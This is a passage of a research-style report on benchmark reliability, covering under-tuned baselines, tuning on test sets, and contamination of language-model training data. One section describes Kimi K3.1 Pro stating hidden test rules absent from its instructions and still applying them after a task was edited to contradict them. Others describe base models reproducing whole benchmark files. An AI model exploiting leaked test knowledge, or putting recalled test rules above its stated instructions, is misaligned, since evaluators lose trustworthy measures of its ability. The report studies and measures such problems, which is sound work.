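Nvidia had a similar experience with a much more contested target. Its agent tried more than 500 ideas for speeding up attention, a central calculation in language models, and saved 40 successive versions of the program. In the most favourable setting, the best result was 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, which experts had already carefully optimised. Nvidia's account gives no comparable figure for what engineers would have achieved with the same effort.

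### What a quick gain proves

When a score jumps within days and the model hasn't changed, the model must already have been capable of the higher score. Greenblatt's week with GPT-4o and Poetiq's loop are both examples, and their gains are too large to be due to chance. Another week of work might have raised the scores further. A low score on a neglected benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do better.

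The size of the jump reflects capability as well as effort. The 900 teams of 2020 reached 20%, but they could not have used Greenblatt's method however hard they tried, because no language model of the time could write the programs. The 1,430 teams of 2024 had models that could, or the techniques that came with them. Effort and capability multiply each other here, much as labour and capital do in the idea production function.

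A quick gain on one benchmark also doesn't imply an equal gain elsewhere. Muon carried over to much larger models, but a policy for restarting ARC levels probably carries over to very little. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, but R&D World reported that it came third on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Third place doesn't suggest a narrow model, but the near-perfect ARC score did not predict that ranking.

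Another measure of such a gain is how much sooner the score arrived. Greenblatt's 43% stood for about six months before a general-purpose model passed it, and Poetiq's 54% stood for about a week before GPT-5.2 came within a point or so. On ARC-AGI-3, purpose-built systems reached 99% on the public games in mid-July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99% on the hidden games in early September. By this measure, the extra work brought each score forward by between a week and six months. The true figure may be larger, because the developers who caught up had been watching the same leaderboards and might have taken longer without the prize.

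## How much claimed progress survives when old methods are tuned equally hard?

A paper that introduces a new method usually compares it with an older one, the baseline. Its authors may spend weeks adjusting the new method but run the baseline with default settings, or copy its score from an earlier paper. The reported gain then mixes the value of the idea with the effort behind it. If S(method, effort) is the score a method reaches with a given amount of tuning effort, then

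reported gain = S(new, high) − S(old, low) = surviving gain + tuning gain

surviving gain = S(new, high) − S(old, high)

tuning gain = S(old, high) − S(old, low)

The tuning gain is how much the old method would have improved with the same effort. Researchers can measure it by going back and tuning the old method properly.

Weak baselines are common. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) collects results from papers on models that learn from networks, such as the bonds in a molecule. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one baseline scored significantly worse than another paper had already reported for the same method. On ENZYMES, a protein benchmark, the reported state of the art even fell, although the best score to date cannot fall. Weak baselines were less common on OGB, a set of benchmarks whose maintained leaderboard lets authors easily look up the best scores.

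### Old methods that caught up

In 2017, the leading designs for predicting text were newer and more complicated than the LSTM, a network from the 1990s that reads text one piece at a time. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used the same automatic tuning for the LSTM and two newer designs. The LSTM outperformed both, and tuning it was enough to set new records on two standard benchmarks, Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2.

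*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) did the same for GANs, image generators trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. With enough tuning and random restarts, most versions reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original GAN.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural recommender systems in 2019 and could reproduce only seven. According to *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), simpler methods could often beat six of the seven. A year later, Musgrave and colleagues examined metric learning, which trains networks to recognise similar images. Papers in the field had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave and colleagues found only a marginal improvement when every method used the same network and an equally long search for settings.

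On ImageNet, retraining old networks showed how much newer training methods could add. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello and colleagues retrained a 200-layer version of ResNet, the design that won the 2015 contest. With the old training methods, it labelled 79.0% of the photographs correctly at the first guess. Newer methods raised this to 82.2%, and two small changes to the architecture raised it to 83.4%. The newer training methods contributed 3.2 of the 4.4 points gained, or 73%. In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Wightman and colleagues improved the 50-layer version from about 76% to 80.4% without changing its architecture.

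Papers that compared a new architecture with ResNet's old score therefore credited the architecture with gains that partly came from the training recipe. Those gains were still real, and other networks could use the same methods. But several of the methods did not exist in 2015, so retraining an old network with them measures more than tuning effort. To find out what the record would have been at constant tuning effort, researchers would have to use only methods known at the time.

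### One comparison in full

LoRA adapts a large language model to a new task using less memory and computation than retraining all its weights. It leaves the model's weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W. Dozens of papers have proposed improvements to LoRA. One variant, PiSSA, starts A and B from the most important components of W, while plain LoRA starts with random values in A and zeros in B.

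*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 papers on such variants. In 46 of them, the researchers had not tuned the learning rate of plain LoRA, meaning they had tried fewer than three values. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and a bad choice can make any method perform badly.

The most detailed search used Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, which Lee and colleagues trained on 100,000 maths examples and tested on two sets of maths problems. They tried 12 learning rates, from 0.000011 to 0.0063, with three batch sizes (the number of examples per step) and trained each combination three times. That makes 36 settings and 108 training runs per method. With a batch size of 128, the results for plain LoRA and PiSSA included these:

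| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 6.95% | 11.80% | +4.85 |
| 0.0002 | 15.92% | 19.61% | +3.69 |
| 0.00036 | 18.58% | 20.65% | +2.07 |
| 0.0011 | 20.32% | 16.91% | −3.41 |
| Best rate for each | 20.32% | 20.65% | +0.33 |

A paper that used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods would have reported a gain of 4.85 points. Tuning the learning rate for each method reduces the gain to 0.33 points, or 7% of the original. Tuning the batch size as well reduces it to 0.22 points, or 5%. Even that gain may be due to chance, because repeated runs with the same settings typically differed by several tenths of a point.

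The table also shows why identical settings do not make a comparison fair. At 0.0011, the same two methods would have produced a paper in favour of plain LoRA. Lee and colleagues explain the difference by the curvature of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. In theory,

best learning rate ∝ 1 / λ

where λ is the curvature in the steepest direction. On another small model, PiSSA's starting point was about ten times as sharply curved as LoRA's, and its best learning rate was about ten times lower.

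These percentages describe a gap within one study, not the gain claimed in the PiSSA paper. That paper reported an improvement of around 10% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a Llama model. When Lee and colleagues tuned the methods on Llama-2-7B, no variant they tested beat plain LoRA by more than 0.43 points on maths, averaged over GSM8K and a harder test. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) similarly found that several variants beat plain LoRA at low learning rates, but that their lead faded as plain LoRA approached its peak performance.

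Lee and colleagues did not test every variant. They mention one, LoRA-One, whose paper reported a gain of about 2% even after a thorough search of learning rates. Some variants may also have advantages that accuracy scores do not measure, such as making the model forget less of what it already knew.

### Optimisers that promised to halve training

An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. Most developers of language models use AdamW. Papers on newer optimisers have typically claimed that they train a model to the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these newer optimisers against a carefully tuned AdamW.

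Several of the earlier papers used AdamW with settings from GPT-3 (2020). Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A paper that used the old settings as its baseline could therefore have reported a twofold speed-up on a model of that size for an optimiser no better than tuned AdamW.

They tuned each optimiser one setting at a time. Starting close to the settings in the optimiser's own paper, they tried every value on a grid for one setting, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this for each setting until nothing improved. On larger models they retuned only the settings whose best values changed with model size or the amount of data. For the largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated the settings from the smaller ones.

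To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss L after training on an amount of data D,

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

where α, B and β are constants for each model size. The curve gives the amount of data AdamW would need to match another optimiser's loss, and dividing this by the data the other optimiser used gives the speed-up.

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest were Muon, which the NanoGPT speedrun had made popular, and others that treat each weight matrix as a whole. Their speed-up over AdamW fell from up to 1.4-fold on the smallest models to about 1.1-fold on the largest. A twofold speed-up would reduce the training data needed by 50%, while a 1.1-fold speed-up reduces it by 9%, so less than a fifth of the claimed saving remained on the largest models. Across ten benchmarks, the largest models averaged 67.15% with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon.

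Claims held up better when the original paper had tuned the baseline. The paper on Soap, another matrix-based optimiser, searched for AdamW's settings separately, and its claimed 1.4-fold speed-up was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. But tuning is not always enough. The Sophia paper tuned AdamW's learning rate before claiming a twofold speed-up, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW work best at a much lower rate than usual. With shuffled data, Sophia was not significantly faster than AdamW on models below 500 million parameters.

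Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage shrinks with size. They argue that tiny errors in tuning large models can distort the comparison. In language modelling, loss falls very slowly as computing power C increases, roughly as C^(−0.05). For small changes, this gives

relative change in computing power ≈ −(1 / 0.05) × relative change in loss

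A setting that makes the loss 2% worse therefore looks like a 40% difference in computing power, which is enough to hide a real 1.4-fold speed-up or create a false one.

Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimiser on a model with 190 million parameters and used theory to calculate the settings for larger ones. Muon, Soap and a related optimiser, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when they left the settings unchanged as the model grew. They also tried doubling and halving the calculated settings on the larger models, including AdamW's, and found no improvement, so the AdamW baseline was not obviously weak.

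Wen and colleagues trained on up to eight times as much data per parameter as the other study and used larger batches. Neither study went beyond 1.4 billion parameters, so the dispute about larger models remains open. Moonshot AI's use of Muon for Kimi K2 shows that it works at a much larger scale, but not how much faster it is than AdamW there. In both studies, Muon beat a well-tuned AdamW on small models, so the advance survived retuning, although the original claim of a twofold gain did not.

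### Reasoning models on a level field

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, along with smaller models trained to imitate it. Other groups trained these smaller models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and reported large gains on maths contests.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested the models without retraining them. They ran every model, including the one the others had started from, on the same hardware and software, and chose the best sampling settings for each, such as how much randomness to allow in its answers. This puts the models on an equal footing in how they are prompted and sampled, but does not correct for differences in how they were trained.

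The AIME contest of 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing nothing but the random seed moved scores on small tests like this one by 5 to 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore averaged ten runs:

| Model with 1.5 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, the starting point | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
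| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. In the new test they gained between 0.2 and 2.6 points on AIME 2024, which is not statistically significant. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points on the 2024 contest and 8.0 on the 2025 one. The ten runs had standard deviations of 4.8 points for R1-Distill and 6.6 for DeepScaleR, so the standard error of the 8.3-point lead is

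√((4.8² + 6.6²) / 10) ≈ 2.6 points

The lead is more than three times as large, and random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation.

Training on worked solutions written by R1 did better. With this training, OpenThinker, which started from Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, rose from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. Gains this large are hard to attribute to a badly tested baseline.

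The choice of baseline matters as much as its settings. Oat-Zero, a raw maths model from Alibaba further trained with reinforcement learning, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, up from 64.3% for the raw model. Alibaba's own finished version scored 82.9%, so Oat-Zero was 15 points above the raw model but 3.5 points below the finished one. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero scored higher than Alibaba's finished version, 28.0% to 15.7%.

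### The dispute over equal tuning

The simplest rule is to allow every method the same number of trials. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) would also require the same search procedure, since a better search could by itself explain a difference in results. But equal trials can favour methods with fewer settings. Suppose a method works well only when each setting falls within a particular third of its range. With three settings, a random trial has a 1 in 27 chance of success, so 100 trials will almost certainly include one. With seven settings, the chance is 1 in 2,187, and 100 trials have less than a 5% chance of including a success.

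In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) measured how much the ranking depends on such rules. They used AlgoPerf, a benchmark that times how long an optimiser takes to train each of nine networks to a target. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each of four optimisers. The score is the time allowed divided by the time needed, averaged over the nine networks. Some of the times are extrapolated.

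| Optimiser | Settings searched | One combination for all tasks | Best combination for each task | Combinations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 70% |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 71% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 | 85% |

Muon is clearly the fastest when tuned for each task. If one combination of settings has to serve for every task, NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, is slightly ahead. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo has the highest expected score because it almost never fails. A company that trains one enormous model cannot run 100 full trials, so it may benefit more from an optimiser that works the first time than from one that does better after extensive tuning.

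Ease of tuning is therefore an advantage in itself, and comparing only peak scores misses it. *OmniOpt* (2026), a survey of optimisers, points out that some are meant to work over a wider range of learning rates, not to reach a lower loss. PiSSA has some of this advantage too. At a learning rate of 0.0011 on Llama-2-7B, it still scored about 27% on both maths and code, while the other methods fell to nearly zero on at least one.

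*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) notes that copying AdamW's settings can also be unfair to the new method, and lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline. Such a search takes too much compute for large models, so *ARO* (2026) tunes Adam, AdamW's predecessor, and then scales the other optimisers' weight updates to a comparable average size. This takes less compute, but it assumes that an update size that suits Adam also suits the other optimisers.

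Benchmarks can rank optimisers differently even when the tuning is thorough. Another benchmark from 2025, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked Muon below two other new optimisers, AdEMAMix and Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size, since Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches at most a quarter as large. Small batches make each update noisier, which favours optimisers that average over many updates.

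Speed-ups from AI agents that tune software may also be measured against a program that nobody has tried to make fast. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), an agent's best version of one small routine ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive program in the starting file, but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable baseline. A speed-up reported by the Japanese company Sakana also fell from 3.13-fold to 1.49-fold against a similarly reasonable baseline, with no change to the code.

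A good score after tuning does not prove that the new idea helped. AlgoPerf's main ranking in 2026 had 13 entries, each using one combination of settings for all nine tasks. Second place went to a version of AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average to AdamW. This version phased in the average over 500,000 training steps, but the tasks were designed for at most 113,000, so the average was barely used and the entry was, in effect, a well-tuned AdamW. Another version, which did use the slow average, came twelfth.

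## Does heavy use of a test set exaggerate ability?

Retuning an old method means scoring it again on the same test, and researchers have scored systems on the popular tests for many years. Papers With Code counted more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out that this count leaves out the many evaluations behind each paper.

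Heavy use can make a test less reliable in two ways. In adaptive overfitting, researchers choose among systems by their test scores, and the systems they choose gradually come to fit quirks of those particular questions. This can happen even if researchers see only the scores. In contamination, the questions themselves, or close copies of them, get into the training data. An image classifier trained on a fixed set of labelled photographs is mainly at risk of adaptive overfitting, while a language model trained on text from the internet is at risk of both.

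### How much a score can give away

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when an analyst uses each result from a data set to decide what to try next. If someone chooses k systems in advance and scores them on n questions, luck distorts the scores by roughly √(ln k / n) at most. If each system may depend on earlier scores, the distortion can reach about √(k / n), which grows much faster as k increases.

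An example shows why. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits random answers. Each submission misses 50% by about 1.3 points on average, in one direction or the other. The contestant reverses every submission that scored below 50%, so that all of them now score slightly above it, and then answers each question by a majority vote among them. The expected score of this final entry is

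Φ(√(2k / πn))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve.

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% |

The middle column reflects only the luck of picking the best of many independent entries. The last column is far higher because the contestant used a thousand scores to work out many of the answers. The final entry would still get 50% on new questions.

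Avrim Blum and Hardt proposed a defence in *The Ladder* (2015). Their leaderboard shows a contestant a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by more than a set step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of five points in the example above, only about one random submission in 1,300 would reveal anything. In theory, the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of

(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

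On a test of 1,000 questions, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises this bound by only 14%. Real improvements smaller than the step get no credit, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the step from the data.

### Why the old image tests held up

Recht and colleagues tested whether heavy use of a test set exaggerates ability in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs than on the original test set, and 3 to 15 points lower on a similar replacement for CIFAR-10.

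The models kept nearly the same order despite drops of that size, and those with higher scores on the old test tended to lose slightly less. If years of overuse had caused the drops through adaptive overfitting, the newer, higher-scoring models should have lost more, because they had benefited from more years of choices made on the old photographs. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reviews this work and attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images.

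On ImageNet, one such difference is now fairly well understood. Recht and colleagues tried to match the new photographs to the old ones by how many annotators agreed with each label. With only a few annotators per photograph, some ambiguous pictures looked clear by chance and got into the new set, making it harder than intended. Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), which reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to an estimated 3.6.

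Kaggle contests avoid this difficulty. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and the organisers base the final ranking on another part, usually chosen at random from the same pool. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

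Several things probably explain why the theory was too pessimistic. Most researchers adjust settings such as the learning rate rather than trying to extract the answers. These settings affect the whole model and give little control over individual questions. Leading models also tend to fail on the same items, so their scores differ less by chance, and picking the top scorer exaggerates ability less. Finally, researchers mostly build on entries that clearly beat the record and ignore the rest, which is similar to how the Ladder works.

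### Tuning on the test on purpose

According to textbooks, researchers should tune settings on separate validation data and use the test set only once, at the end. Many do not, partly because benchmark organisers often withhold the official test answers. Researchers then tune on the public validation data and report results on it too. Fregonara and colleagues list well-known software that does this for ImageNet, and Google researchers did the same with BERT on language tests.

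They measured the effect by training 36,000 models. For each of five datasets they took eight network designs and repeated the following procedure 30 times:

1. Divide the data afresh into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 combinations of settings at random and train a model with each.
3. Pick the model that scores best on the validation set, and the one that scores best on the test set.
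4. Compare the test scores of the two.

Both choices come from the same 30 models, so the difference is due only to the rule for choosing.

| Dataset | Examples available | Average gain from tuning on the test, in points | Designs that overtook a rival, if only they did it | Change in order if all did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,767 | 1.80 | 5 of 8 | None |
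| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 1.13 | 3 of 8 | None |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 1.28 | 5 of 8 | One swap |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.62 | 4 of 8 | One swap |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.12 | 1 of 8 | None |

Tuning on the test set raised the scores of individual designs by between 0.08 and 2.81 points. The gains were generally larger on small datasets, where chance affects scores more. In 35 of the 40 cases the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. But unlike random variation, which can raise or lower a score, tuning on the test set always raises it.

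The gain also disappeared when Fregonara and colleagues ran the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 replacement photographs from Recht's project. The models tuned on the test set did no better than those tuned properly.

The order of the designs barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test. The best design always stayed first, and the only two swaps were between neighbours too close to separate anyway. When only one design was tuned this way, the effect was more serious: 18 of the 40 designs, each tuned alone, overtook a rival that had followed the rules. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Koleiev and colleagues, in which one model deliberately tuned on the test reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body.

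If all teams tune on the test to the same extent, the tuning raises a record curve by a roughly constant amount and leaves its slope about right. This is a strong assumption, because later entrants to a benchmark that is becoming popular may run thousands of trials, while every design in the experiment got 30. The experiment also used random settings, so no trial depended on an earlier score. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a search that learns from its results could overfit more. Their figures therefore cover only a mild form of the problem, in which every design gets the same number of trials.

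### Fresh questions for language models

Contamination became the larger worry once developers began training on text from the web. Nobody outside the company that trained a model knows which test questions were in its training data, and Hardt argues that this threatens the reliability of the rankings as well as the scores.

An early check was GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new school maths problems written to resemble GSM8K (Zhang, Da and colleagues, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to lose more, as one would expect if they had memorised some of them.

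Any such comparison has to deal with the difficulty that arose with ImageNet:

drop in score = extra difficulty of the new test + lost advantage of familiarity

If the new test is harder, every model should score somewhat lower on it, but familiarity with the old questions helps only models that trained on them. A model trained before the old test existed can therefore serve as a control, because its whole drop must come from difficulty. Zhang and colleagues also checked for extra difficulty by giving both tests to people, who solved the old and new problems at similar rates and could hardly tell them apart.

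MaxxBench applies the idea to programming. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo (2026) built it from DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks in open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never added to the projects, which limits contamination. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks and updated the solutions and tests to match. Many agents did much worse on the changed tasks.

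*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with two Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 75.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% of its attempts at the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell by 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

Each drop is roughly two standard errors or more, even if we count every task as a single observation, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to rule out that the altered tasks are more difficult. The two drops are nearly the same size, which we would expect if the altered tasks were harder for everybody, but also if both models were equally familiar with the originals. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to measure the drop for a model that had certainly never seen DeepSWE.

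Some alterations, such as requiring lowercase filenames, were too small for difficulty to be a good explanation. An agent that ignores such an instruction may be following a habit it learned from similar tasks. If its developer trained it on imitations of DeepSWE tasks, it could have learned that habit without seeing the real ones. Qin and colleagues call such preparation "benchmaxxing" and use "benchleaking" only when the test's own examples enter the training data.

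### Rules that appear only in the hidden tests

A model's written output can be better evidence of contamination than a drop in its score. In Terminal-Bench, agents carry out tasks by typing commands, and hidden tests check the results. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) looked for rules from these tests in the model's reasoning. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such a rule as though it were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict the hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule.

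Qin and colleagues repeated this on Terminal-Bench 4.0, using another AI model to flag any rule the agent stated that was in the hidden tests but not in anything the agent could read. It flagged at least one rule on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and on 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers wrote the start of each model's reasoning themselves, as a request to list its instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

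In one task, the agent has to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't mention vocal ranges, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden tests check. This example is suggestive but not decisive, because music textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, and a model trained on them might guess the ranges. The older model's lower counts roughly indicate how often guesses and the judge's errors produce a match, though a more capable model may also guess better. Guessing does not easily explain a model following a rule that contradicts its instructions.

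Neither study estimates how many points the recall was worth. A model that knows a hidden rule still has to do the task.

### Whole test sets in base models

The clearest evidence comes from base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet trained to act as assistants. Qin and colleagues gave four base models a few solved examples followed by a test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Some wrote further questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although neither the questions nor the answers were in the input.

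After solving one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced the next four problems in order, including a typo in the original, "examble". The matching order suggests that the training data contained whole benchmark files, not just scattered quotations from web pages, though it doesn't show whether anyone included them on purpose.

Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer together. They then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong, and called the result the Anti-Hack score.

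| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the Anti-Hack score is a penalty, not an estimate of ability, because it also gives no credit for leaked questions that the model could have answered anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score drops from 91.2% to 17.2%, when the highest score still possible is 19.9%. Dividing one by the other gives its accuracy on the questions that did not visibly leak:

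17.2 / 19.9 ≈ 86%

On the leaked GSM8K questions, the model's accuracy was about 92%. The same calculation for OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, gives 97% on questions without a detected leak and 99% on leaked ones. If the unleaked questions were a fair comparison, memorisation would have added only about five points to the GSM8K score and one or two to the OpenBookQA score. These figures are probably too low, because a model can remember a question without reproducing it perfectly, whereas the Anti-Hack penalty is too high.

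Strict matching can miss many leaked problems. HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval problems with more thorough tests and different reference programs, yet only 6.1% of it counts as leaked for ERNIE, compared with 96.3% of the original. Matching can also raise false alarms. The WinoGrande test consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model that has read one sentence can produce the other without having seen it. Matching flagged 13% to 14% of that test as leaked for each of the four models, but Qin and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of contamination.

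Popularity alone doesn't determine which tests leak. None of the four models reproduced a complete item from HellaSwag or MATH-500, although developers use both widely. The title's claim that contamination is accelerating is stronger than the evidence supports, because it rests mainly on two recent releases, ERNIE-5.5 and Kimi K3.1. Two of the four base models showed almost no contamination.

### What leading models remembered of SWE-bench Verified

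American developers' models had also seen test material. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description never clearly asked for. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that the parameter was probably added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software Django. That information was in the public release notes, so the model would still have learned it if a developer had removed every SWE-bench file from the training data.

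OpenAI searched more widely by having GPT-5 question three models about every task. It gave GPT-5 the task, its solution, and 15 turns to find a prompt that would make the other model reproduce details from memory. One AI judge rated how much the model had revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away. People then reviewed the strongest cases that OpenAI published. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the exact change to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

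Such a search is a good way to show that a model has seen a problem, but a poor way to measure how much that affected its score. Fifteen turns of questioning can draw out memorised material that the model would never produce while working on the task. OpenAI found that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but it did not publish scores on altered versions of the problems. Anthropic's check on Claude Mythos Preview suggests that memorisation accounted for only a small part of that model's lead.

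OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same search had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

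Some faults made the test too hard, such as hidden tests that rejected correct solutions, while others let incomplete solutions pass. A low score on a fresh test can therefore come from errors in the test, so the gap between Verified and Pro includes the effect of those errors as well as any contamination. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes an audit trail for every leaderboard, with the results of leakage checks and a second score on any cleaned subset of the tasks.

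### Which problem matters more now

For image classifiers and other models trained on a fixed, known set of data, adaptive overfitting is still the main concern. It has usually inflated scores by a few points at most, and it mostly doesn't change how the models rank. The risk is greatest when the test set is small or when one team tunes much more than its rivals.

For language models, contamination now matters more than tuning on the test, chiefly because it affects some models much more than others. Tuning on the test raised the scores of all the designs in the 2026 experiment by similar amounts. Leakage affected almost all of HumanEval for one base model and less than a tenth of it for another, a large enough difference to change which of them holds the record. Scores for base models and coding agents need the most caution, since their best-known tests consist of public text and code. Even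 for these systems, the size of the distortion is uncertain. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks could be too high by as little as a point or two or by more than sixteen points, and only new questions of known difficulty would narrow that range.

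## Do current models do worse on benchmarks that developers do not target?

Leaked questions and heavy tuning raise a model's score mainly on the benchmarks its developer cares about. If these effects are large, models should do noticeably worse on benchmarks that no developer targets. The most direct test of this found only a small gap, which could be due to chance, but the test could not detect some kinds of targeting. Evidence from individual neglected benchmarks is mixed, partly because some of them are also hard.

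### One scale for many benchmarks

A model that scores 70% on a targeted benchmark and 40% on an untargeted one may simply have found the second harder. To allow for this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

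Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only the difference between C and D affects a score, so the scale has no natural zero. It also has no natural unit. They fixed both by giving one anchor benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. In the main analysis the anchor was WinoGrande, the test made of nearly identical sentence pairs. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

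### Comparing targeted and untargeted benchmarks

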